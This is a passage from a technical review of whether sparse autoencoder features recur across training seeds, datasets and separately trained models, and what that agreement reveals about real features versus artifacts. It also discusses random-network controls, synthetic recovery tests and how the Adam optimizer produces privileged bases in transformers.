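The original work has separate evidence that archetypal SAEs recover known objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, gave each SAE one latent per object, and measured how accurately the best latent for each object detected it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 94% and a TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would score 80% on a set of 20 objects, so the 13-point gap understates the difference.

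K-means alone scored 77%, so the centroids don't solve the task by themselves. But Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat this benchmark with an ordinary SAE initialized from centroids, so the archetypal SAE's better recovery could come from the constraint, the initialization, or both.

### Stabilization as a test

Researchers who start from the same centroids will get similar dictionaries and can reuse each other's explanations. But this agreement isn't evidence that the model contains those features, because two latents can match by staying near their shared starting point.

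Brzozowski and Chung propose testing for stabilization, or whether runs that start apart move closer together. Using SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, they measured the average distance from each direction to its nearest neighbor in the other run throughout training, not only in the finished dictionaries.

Archetypal SAEs with randomized weights and corrections began 0.88 apart and were 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary SAEs with random starts ended 0.17 apart. The expected distance for random directions in a dictionary of this size is about 0.87, so the ordinary runs closed about 80% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, and the archetypal runs about 60%. Runs of both kinds grew more alike during training, but the archetypal constraint slowed this. The learning rate fell during the last fifth of training, so we can't tell from these curves where the runs would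 settle on a longer schedule.

Archetypal SAEs with the shared initialization stayed at a distance of zero from each other throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation, where such runs finished 0.170 apart on the same model. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and matching rules, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

Stabilization rules out the starting dictionary as the cause of agreement, but it rules out few other causes. For example, runs with random starts would also converge toward the merged music-and-jazz direction, and the encoder directions of Nanda's ultra-rare latents probably converged in a similar way.

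### Agreement early and late in training

Measuring agreement throughout training can also show that it is temporary. Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned a mod-113 task. When the training procedure resampled dead latents, the mean maximum cosine similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below its level in runs without resampling. The value at epoch 10 was higher than the 0.73 that TopK runs reached after more than 1,000 epochs.

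In the abstract, Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics but gives no more specific mechanism. Resampling may cause the spike through the way it chooses new directions. In Bricken and colleagues' scheme, a dead latent restarts along an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. If two runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, their resampled latents will point in similar directions before any further training. Later training could then make those directions diverge as the latents take on different roles in each run.

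For resampling to produce an average of 0.888, about 84% of latents would need near-perfect matches, assuming the rest match at the chance level of 0.30. Resampling would then have to reach most of the dictionary, which is possible so early in training. Restarting each run's dead latents in independent random directions would test this conjecture. If it is right, the spike should disappear.

In Liu's small transformer, reconstruction settled by epoch 20, long before agreement did, so stable reconstruction doesn't show that agreement has stopped changing. The delay can also distort comparisons between SAEs of different widths. On Pythia-410M, agreement had appeared to depend on a threshold in the ratio of latents to the effective dimension of the activations. With enough training, SAEs with ratios from 1.3 to 10 all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline, and the apparent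 threshold disappeared. Low agreement in a wide SAE may therefore only mean that training was too short.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raises agreement between decoder directions faster than it raises agreement in the latents' activations and effects.

### One seed for a whole collection

Using the same initialization seed can affect comparisons between layers as well as between runs. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in that collection had the same initialization seed. They think the positive matching results likely depend on this.

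The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has the same coordinates at every layer. If two dictionaries of equal size were trained on different layers with the same seed, latents at the same position in each would start in the same direction. Latents that moved little during training would still match, whether or not the model carried a feature from one layer to the next.

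Some of the matches must still reflect real persistence, since each layer's input includes the output of earlier layers. A researcher could gauge the problem without training anything, by counting the matched latents that have the same position in both dictionaries. If position had no influence, a one-to-one matching would contain about one such pair on average, whatever the size of the dictionary. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed would then show how many matches remain.

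### What each study varied

Many multi-seed studies change the initial weights but present the data in the same order every time.

| Study | Initial weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Varied | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Varied | Same |
| Lim and colleagues | Varied | Same |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Varied | Same |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Encoder varied, decoder same | Varied |
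| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | Varied | Varied, with different text samples |
| Li | Varied | Varied |
| *Beyond SAEs* | Varied | Varied |

The entry for Song and colleagues relies on Brzozowski and Chung, who inspected the code. The program sets the global random state once, before any SAE trains, so every run receives the same sequence of batches.

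The ablation with ordinary SAEs roughly shows how much the starting decoder matters compared with the other random choices. In vision, sharing the decoder cut the distance between runs from 0.433 to 0.068, so it accounted for most of the disagreement. In language, the distance fell only from 0.200 to 0.112, so more than half came from the encoder's initial weights and the data order. However, some of the drop may have come from starting at centroids, which may be better starting points than random directions, rather than from sharing the decoder. A cleaner experiment would give both runs the same random weights and shuffle only the data.

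Differences in what the seed controls can't explain every conflict between studies. Two studies varied only the initial weights but reached opposite results. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with an L1 penalty in the settings they chose, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. In a public discussion cited by Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested that different numbers of dead latents might explain part of the disagreement.

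### Changing the training text

Runs can also agree because they all see the same data. Fel and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement among ordinary SAEs when they altered 5% or 10% of the dataset between runs. But agreement was already low on unchanged data, so we can infer little from this about how much the data contributed.

Larger changes in the training data clearly reduce the share of latents that match. In one researcher's experiments with GPT-2, about 55% of latents had a match when two SAEs differed only in their seed. The figure was 29% between SAEs trained on the Pile and on RedPajama, two broad collections of text, even though those runs had the same initialization seed. It was 6% between RedPajama and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

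When SAEs are trained on different datasets, a missing match is weak evidence against a feature. Paulo and Belrose's latent for country names in U.S. Supreme Court citations would not fire on children's stories, so an SAE trained on TinyStories could not learn it even if the language model represents the feature. A fairer comparison would include only latents that fire reasonably often on both datasets.

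A match across collections, like those that Peng and colleagues found in text embeddings, is better evidence of structure, because quirks of one collection are unlikely to produce it. But some regularities hold in nearly all text. The word "short" begins with S in every English corpus, so absorption could leave the same gap in a "starts with S" latent even when the data changes. Ruling out that kind of artifact requires changing the training objective or testing how the model uses the latent's direction.

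### Weight penalties

Several recent methods raise agreement between runs. The archetypal case gives reason to ask whether each method's runs started from different initializations and whether the method also recovers known features better.

Some methods don't train SAEs independently. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, a method proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2024 that trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. This may produce better dictionaries, but agreement between the SAEs can't be used as evidence of structure, because training directly encourages it.

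Jedryszek and Crook's own method penalizes the squared weights of the encoder and decoder. They hold the decoder directions at length one, so in practice the penalty acts on the encoder. On Pythia-70M with TopK SAEs, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% without the penalty to about 35% with it. A shared initialization is unlikely to explain the increase, because the SAEs without the penalty used the same initialization scheme.

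The penalty also made about 90% of the latents collapse. With 40 active at a time, 1,699 of 16,384 remained live. The percentage of latents that were shared rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare their SAEs with unpenalized ones of about 1,700 latents. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller dictionaries, so much of the gain could disappear in that comparison.

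They didn't test recovery on data with known features either. Their indirect evidence comes from steering. They added a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model generated text, and another language model judged whether the text had shifted toward the latent's explanation. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

That comparison covers only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalized SAE did. If the other 115 counted as failures, the penalized SAE's rate would be 72 successes in 900 attempts, or 8.0%, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

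In separate work from 2026, Brzozowski and Chung use a related method that fixes the inner product between each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. They report better reconstruction, fewer dead latents and more agreement across seeds.

### Optimizing the code for each input

*Beyond SAEs* introduces Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which replaces the encoder with a separate search for a good sparse code for each activation. An iterative algorithm first chooses which latents to use under an L1 penalty, and a few more steps then adjust their strengths without the penalty. ConSDL then uses the reconstruction error to update the dictionary. An extra loss term penalizes similar directions among latents that fire together.

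In these runs, the seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. Across four models, three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six other kinds of SAE but only 1.9% above the best of them. The correlation between matched latents' activations showed a larger gain, 13.3% over the best alternative. Training the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE.

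Better codes alone don't raise agreement. On Pythia-160M, per-input coding without readjusting strengths left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead and gave an average cosine of only 0.29. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder also improved reconstruction on that model but reduced agreement.

Recovery did improve on synthetic data. *Beyond SAEs* used between 3,072 and 12,288 known features in 768 dimensions, and ConSDL recovered nearly all of them in all 16 settings. With 12,288 equally common features, the average cosine between a TopK SAE's directions and the true ones was only 0.18. Across methods and settings, agreement and recovery had a correlation of 0.90.

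But these features occur independently of one another and point in random directions. The correlation shows that agreement tracks recovery when features don't depend on one another in the way that a feature for jazz depends on a feature for music.

In one ablation in *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between runs rose as the dictionary got worse. On the image model CLIP, removing the loss term that penalizes similar latents raised the average cosine from 0.78 to 0.85. It also left 5,564 of 12,288 latents as near-duplicates, compared with one when the term was present. If both runs contain many copies of the same directions, the copies in one can match those in the other, which raises the score without adding any shared features.

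ConSDL doesn't exclude merged directions. Suppose the L1 penalty is small in the music and jazz example. Once the strengths are readjusted, the true dictionary and the merged one both reconstruct every input exactly, so minimizing reconstruction error doesn't move training away from either. The extra loss term also has no effect, because the true directions are perpendicular and the merged latent fires alone.

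The learned dictionaries give a practical reason for this concern. With 3,072 latents on CLIP, ConSDL learned a latent for golden retrievers. With 12,288, it learned six related latents that responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Each had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original latent and about 0.5 with the other five. ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98.

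*Beyond SAEs* presents the six latents as finer-grained concepts, and they may be. But if six narrower latents had each absorbed one common retriever direction, their cosines would be about the same, as with the crowded latents in Lim and colleagues' study. The model might then represent "retriever" once, while every run spreads it over several latents. The test that Chanin and colleagues ran on the "short" latent could help distinguish these explanations.

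## Tests on random networks and on data with known features

A researcher can also replace the model under study with one whose weights are random. This network has learned nothing, so any features an SAE finds in it come from the input text, the network's architecture or the SAE method. If those features were as easy to interpret as a trained model's and reappeared across seeds as reliably, neither property would be evidence that an SAE had found something the model learned.

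A feature found in a random network can still be real structure. The network gives each token its own vector, called an embedding, and passes it through fixed layers. A latent that fires on the word "papers" therefore describes a real property of the activations, even though training had no part in it. Comparing trained networks with random ones separates what a model learned from everything else, which isn't quite the same as separating structure from artifacts.

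### Scores that random networks also get

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
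- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that a word never looks the same twice

The last version is a negative control. Its latents cannot respond consistently to any word, so explanations of them should be useless.

A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE. It then had to judge, from an explanation alone, whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the latent fires. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the two versions.

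The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. But the scores are also insensitive to SAE quality. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time, reconstruction was clearly worse, but the explanation scores hardly changed.

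The trained and random networks did differ in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomized ones. Typical latents from the randomized versions of the largest model fired on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Such latents are easy to explain, which is enough for a high score. Only the trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

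It makes sense that a random network has features an SAE can find. If an activation is $x = Dz$ with sparse coefficients $z$, multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A random linear layer changes the dictionary but not the coefficients, so sparse structure in the embeddings survives it. Random nonlinear layers may also add sparsity. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed structureless Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. An SAE could encode the outputs almost as sparsely as it could when the inputs were built from known sparse features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in transformers.

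### Whether the features of a random network recur

Heap and colleagues trained with five seeds on the smallest model and used them to put error bars on the scores. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the dictionaries from different seeds directly. They repeated their GPT-2 procedure on a randomly initialized GPT-2, keeping the same SAE settings and varying only the SAE's initial weights between runs. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable. This held over a wide range of similarity thresholds, while the trained model kept a large stable group. Explanation scores could still be high on the random network, so in this test cross-seed agreement distinguished the trained network from the random one where explanation scores could not.

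The random network's latents recurred far less often than the trained model's, even though the SAEs on both networks had the same objective, optimizer and similarity measure, and the runs on each network saw the same text in the same order. These shared conditions produced little agreement by themselves, so the trained model's recurring latents are less likely to be artifacts of the SAE method and the text. If the random network's latents had recurred as often, the method and the text would have been enough to explain recurrence, and multi-seed studies would have shown little about what models learn.

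A random-network control doesn't rule out artifacts that arise only when the model has been trained. An SAE can merge "music" and "jazz" only if the model represents both, which a random network hasn't been trained to do. Nanda's ultra-rare cluster probably depended on neurons that were nearly inactive across the dataset, and a random network may have no such neurons. A systematic artifact like these would appear in every run on the trained model but not in the control, just as a learned feature would.

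The collapse also doesn't show that the random network's latents were noise. If most of them represent single tokens, different runs may cover different tokens, as may happen with the spelling latents of the trained GPT-2. I doubt that this explains all of the collapse, because runs would presumably still agree on the most common tokens. A dictionary with more latents than the vocabulary has tokens would test it.

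Heap and colleagues found that networks with noise matched to the trained weights resembled trained models more closely than untrained networks did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. These networks are therefore a harder control, and low agreement between seeds on them would be stronger evidence that recurrence depends on what the model learned.

### Freezing part of the SAE

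Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized part of the SAE in three baselines. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values, the second does the same to the encoder directions, and the third, called "soft-frozen", keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The rest of the SAE trains as usual.

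In the headline comparisons, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing tests how well the single best latent for a concept, such as a profession or a language, can classify text. Editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

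The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no baseline does well on everything. These are the results for SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

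Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. An edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5, because the editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder's editing score exceeds 0.5 by only a quarter as much as the trained SAE's. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, the editing test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. A frozen SAE there explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527.

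Across layers and models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore usually helps, but it helps surprisingly little on the measures that researchers use as evidence of meaningful features.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $f$ is any feature perpendicular to $r$. Its cosine with $f$ is then 0.6, while the best chance match in a dictionary of this size would be about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature is very unlikely to have a cosine of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, but a latent can represent a feature usefully without being that closely aligned with it. The encoder can also detect $f$ exactly, and explanation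 scores depend on when a latent fires.

They tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. This is better evidence that the scores don't require decoder directions to match features.

Korznikov and colleagues did not measure agreement between seeds, but the geometry largely determines the result. Frozen decoders from independent starts would match only at chance level. Two soft-frozen latents that moved as far as possible from their starting directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ toward the same feature $f$ would be $0.8r_1+0.6f$ and $0.8r_2+0.6f$. Their cosine would be about 0.36, below the usual 0.7 threshold. Cross-seed agreement can therefore identify these baselines when the other scores can't. If the runs shared a starting dictionary, however, frozen decoders would agree perfectly without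 having learned anything.

### Reconstruction without recovery

A synthetic test can show directly whether an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set the average number active to the correct value.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered almost none. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. All three still explained about 67% of the variance.

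In a second test, the features ranged from very common to extremely rare. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the failure look larger than it would if we weighted features by how often they fire. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. About a third of the features fire on fewer than one input in 10,000, which is the range of the ultra-rare latents. A low recovery rate is therefore partly a failure to learn very rare features. Rarity doesn't explain the failure in the first test, because every feature there was equally common.

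On real GPT-2 activations, Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK had almost identical shares of stable latents, 52.2% and 52.3%. If the large difference in their recovery carried over to GPT-2, it didn't show up in agreement. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that it doesn't carry over, since TopK did no better than the other architectures against frozen baselines on real activations. Either way, we can't infer how well an architecture recovers features in real data from its agreement score.

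### The case for consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. Researchers who steer a model, remove a feature or build a circuit from features assume that the features are well defined. If the features change with the seed, conclusions based on them may change too. Some researchers reply that SAEs offer only a useful decomposition, which need not be unique. Song and colleagues answer that a useful decomposition is more valuable if its parts are stable, and they cite an average matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M as evidence that stability is achievable.

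They also argue that agreement between runs can be used as a proxy for recovery of the true features when those features are unknown. To test this, they generated data from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three directions active at a time, and trained five SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. TopK SAEs with 16 latents and the correct sparsity recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Agreement between runs rose along with recovery during training and ended at a similar level.

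SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63. In so few dimensions, the best match for a random direction averages about 0.68, and one-to-one matching can only lower that average, so 0.63 may be no better than chance. The test therefore compares a method that works with one that may have failed completely, and an indicator could pass it and still miss smaller errors.

Song and colleagues then made the data more like language by sorting 800 features into ten clusters, some much more common than others. Each input combined features from a single cluster. An SAE with only 80 latents assigned a disproportionate number of them to the common clusters. Under their fitted formula, the most common cluster would get about 38 latents for its 80 features, and the rarest would get one or two. The SAE also recovered features better in the common clusters.

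In a larger version of this data, latents that fired more often also agreed more closely across runs. Together, these results suggest that frequent features are easier to recover and more likely to recur. But one experiment measured recovery and the other measured agreement, so the results don't show that the individual latents that recurred were correct.

### The wrong number of active latents

TopK SAEs need a value for $k$, and nobody knows the right one for a language model. David Chanin and a coauthor argued in 2025 that a wrong value makes SAEs mix correlated features. The question here is whether every run would mix them in the same way.

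A small invented example suggests that artifacts can reappear across seeds. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular features of length one. Only $f_1$ is present on 20% of inputs, only $f_2$ on 5%, and both on 10%. The remaining inputs are zero. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two latents and no bias, and at most $k$ latents can be active on each input. The true dictionary reconstructs every input exactly when $k=2$, but when $k=1$ it has to leave out one feature whenever both are present.

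| Dictionary with $k=1$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ (the truth) | 0.100 |
| $f_2$ and a mixture leaning toward $f_1$ | 0.059 |
| $f_1$ and a mixture leaning toward $f_2$ | 0.022 |

The best dictionary keeps $f_1$ and uses the other latent both for $f_2$ alone and for the two features together. Write that latent's direction as $\sin\varphi\,f_1+\cos\varphi\,f_2$. Minimizing the error gives

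$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\times 0.10}{0.05} = 4,$$

so the direction is about $0.62f_1+0.79f_2$. Every run that reaches the minimum learns this mixture. It matches $f_2$ above the 0.7 threshold, so even a researcher who knew the true features might count it as correct.

If $f_1$ alone, $f_2$ alone and the pair were equally common, two mirror-image dictionaries would tie for the lowest error, and different seeds could reach different ones. But the one-to-one matches between those two dictionaries have cosines of 0.85, so the runs would still count as agreeing under the usual threshold.

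Song and colleagues report the opposite in their synthetic data, where both recovery and agreement fell when $k$ was too small or too large. I think the two results are compatible. When features occur in random combinations, no pair is much better to merge than any other, so different runs can merge different pairs. When two features occur together unusually often, as "music" and "jazz" do, training favors mixing them in every run. Neither their experiment nor the invented example shows how often this happens in a trained SAE with thousands of latents. A direct test would plant correlated pairs in synthetic data, set $k$ too low and compare the mixed directions across seeds.

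Setting $k$ too high creates a different problem. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. At $k=4$, the SAEs recovered all 22 features in each of three runs. At $k=13$, the reconstruction error was 34 times smaller, but on average only 11% of the features had a match above 0.9. With 13 directions available in an 8-dimensional space, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without using the true features.

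Such freedom should make runs disagree, as they did in Pythia-70M with 256 active latents. Longer training didn't raise agreement there, although Lim and colleagues found that it did with 64 and 128. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning that $k$ may be too large.

High agreement is a less reliable sign that $k$ is right. In GPT-2, the share of stable latents kept rising as $k$ fell from 80 to 32. A smaller $k$ might bring the SAE closer to the true features, or it might make every run settle on the same mixtures. Song and colleagues recommend choosing $k$ by agreement, and they tuned their own SAEs on Pythia by picking the settings with the highest agreement, but this procedure can't distinguish the two possibilities. Peng and colleagues' theory guarantees recovery only if $k$ is suitable, although their simulations suggest that the choice need not be exact.

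### When agreement tracks recovery

The table compares average matched cosines from Song and colleagues' TopK experiments with the agreement between runs that reach the lowest loss in the two invented examples of merged features.

| Setting | Match to true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, 16 latents, correct $k$ | 0.97 | About the same |
| 80 features, 160 latents | 0.95 | 0.77 |
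| 800 features, 80 latents | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Two co-occurring features, $k$ too small | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Music and jazz under an L1 penalty | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In Song and colleagues' experiments, agreement was never much higher than recovery, and they describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. The invented examples violate this bound. Agreement tracks recovery when a run's errors depend on its random choices, because separate runs then seldom make the same errors. Errors are likely to depend on random choices when features occur in varied combinations, the dictionary is about the right size and $k$ is close to correct. When the data and objective favor one particular error, agreement can rise as recovery falls.

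Agreement can also understate how many latents are correct, as it did for the SAEs with twice as many latents as features. A researcher who discarded every latent without a match would then lose some correct ones.

A latent can closely match a true direction without detecting the feature. In Bal's toy network, some pairs of features have exactly opposite directions. A measure that ignores sign can match both features to the same latent, which fires for only one of them. Among features with a match above 0.9, Bal found that 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE had a matched latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, it was 17 of 22. Both recovery and agreement tests should therefore check the sign and compare when the latents fire.

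The most useful missing experiment would measure both recovery and agreement across seeds on data with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues have run their four architectures on SynthSAEBench, which has such correlations. Raising the number of active latents from 20 to 100 improved recovery for all four; for TopK, it rose from 0.64 to 0.83. Repeating those runs with several seeds would show whether agreement improves too, or whether the SAEs with too few active latents already agree on the wrong directions.

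## Agreement between separately trained models

Retraining the language model as well as the SAE removes another shared condition, since the SAEs no longer all depend on the same model weights. If a direction arose only from one model's random initialization, a model with a different initialization should have no counterpart to it.

Comparing separately trained models can expose some artifacts but not others. Nanda's ultra-rare latents probably got their shared direction from a few quiet neurons. A second model would have different quiet neurons, so a similar cluster might form but fire on different tokens. The merged direction for music and jazz would appear in both models, as long as they were trained on similar text and both SAEs use an L1 penalty.

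A missing match between separately trained models is also weaker evidence of an artifact than a missing match between SAEs trained on the same model. One network may have learned a feature that another did not, and that feature is still structure in the first network. Retraining the model only tests whether networks of this kind tend to learn the feature.

### Neurons and features that recur

Researchers compared separately trained networks long before SAEs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks share individual features or only the low-dimensional spaces that groups of features span. Their three alignment methods were pairing neurons one to one, predicting one neuron from a few in the other network, and clustering the neurons of both. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) summarize the finding as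 networks sharing subspaces but not the exact directions within them. Gerasimov and colleagues later proposed much the same account of unstable SAE latents.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that recur. They took five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random initializations, and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. For neuron $i$ in the first model, they calculated

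$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big),$$

where $\rho^m_{ij}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of another model $m$. The baseline $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ replaces that model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, against a baseline of 0.25, scores 0.55 and passes their threshold of 0.5.

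Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues had chosen identical architectures and data as the most favorable conditions for finding matches, so they expected to find fewer between models that differed more.

The neurons that recurred usually had clear interpretations. One fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another in medical text. The recurring neurons were usually off and occasionally very active, as a detector for one specific thing should be. The activations of the other neurons looked roughly like a normal distribution.

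Models can share many features even when few of their neurons recur. Suppose three features vary independently and with equal variance. A neuron in model A sums features 1 and 2, and its closest counterpart in model B sums features 1 and 3. Their correlation is 0.5, which falls below the threshold once the baseline is subtracted, although both models may represent all three features. This is a reason to compare SAE latents instead of neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did with their two one-layer transformers. Lim and colleagues cite a similar result from Lan and colleagues (2024), who found that the spaces formed by SAE features recur across language models, especially in middle layers.

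*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked recurring, or "universal", neurons through training in five GPT-2 models. These neurons appeared early and became more common, and over 80% still counted as universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly raised the models' loss. Gurnee and colleagues had found that such neurons have unusually large weights, so some of this effect may come from those large weights rather than from universality.

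### Why Adam treats coordinates differently

Models trained from different seeds still usually share an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most transformers learn with Adam or a close variant. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write its update as

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}.$$

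Here $\hat M_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat V_t$ is a running average of its squared entries, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Adam divides each entry separately, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (0.9, 0.1). On the first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so it subtracts a multiple of (1, 1) from the weights. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, −0.57), and Adam subtracts a multiple of (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The two steps point 45 degrees apart. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would subtract a multiple of (0.9, 0.1) with either set of axes.

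In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) connected this property of Adam to a puzzle about transformers. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices that could compensate for any rotation, so no coordinate should be special. But Tim Dettmers had found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any others. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 of these outliers in a typical layer.

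They measured the effect by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest:

$$\text{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\big)^2}.$$

The average runs over the coordinates of one activation vector, and $\mu$ is their mean. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding one coordinate with the value 20 to 1,279 such draws raises the kurtosis to about 74. A random rotation would spread that value over all the coordinates, at about 0.56 each, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

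Elhage and colleagues tested other explanations first:

- They replaced the normalization step with one that treats all coordinates alike. The outliers remained.
- They rotated a trained model's weights. Its loss barely changed, so the finished model did not need those particular axes.
- They trained a model whose layers all computed in one set of axes while the residual stream used another. The residual stream's kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, but the activations inside the layers still had heavy tails.
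- They gave every read and write its own rotation. The heavy tails nearly disappeared, and the model still trained as well as before.

Adam was the strongest remaining suspect. Elhage and colleagues blamed it only provisionally, because they had not trained a model with any other optimizer.

### What disappears under other optimizers

For *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

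Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, looked for an optimizer that keeps Adam's speed but doesn't favor particular axes. Their OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

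| Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (also scales each coordinate) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
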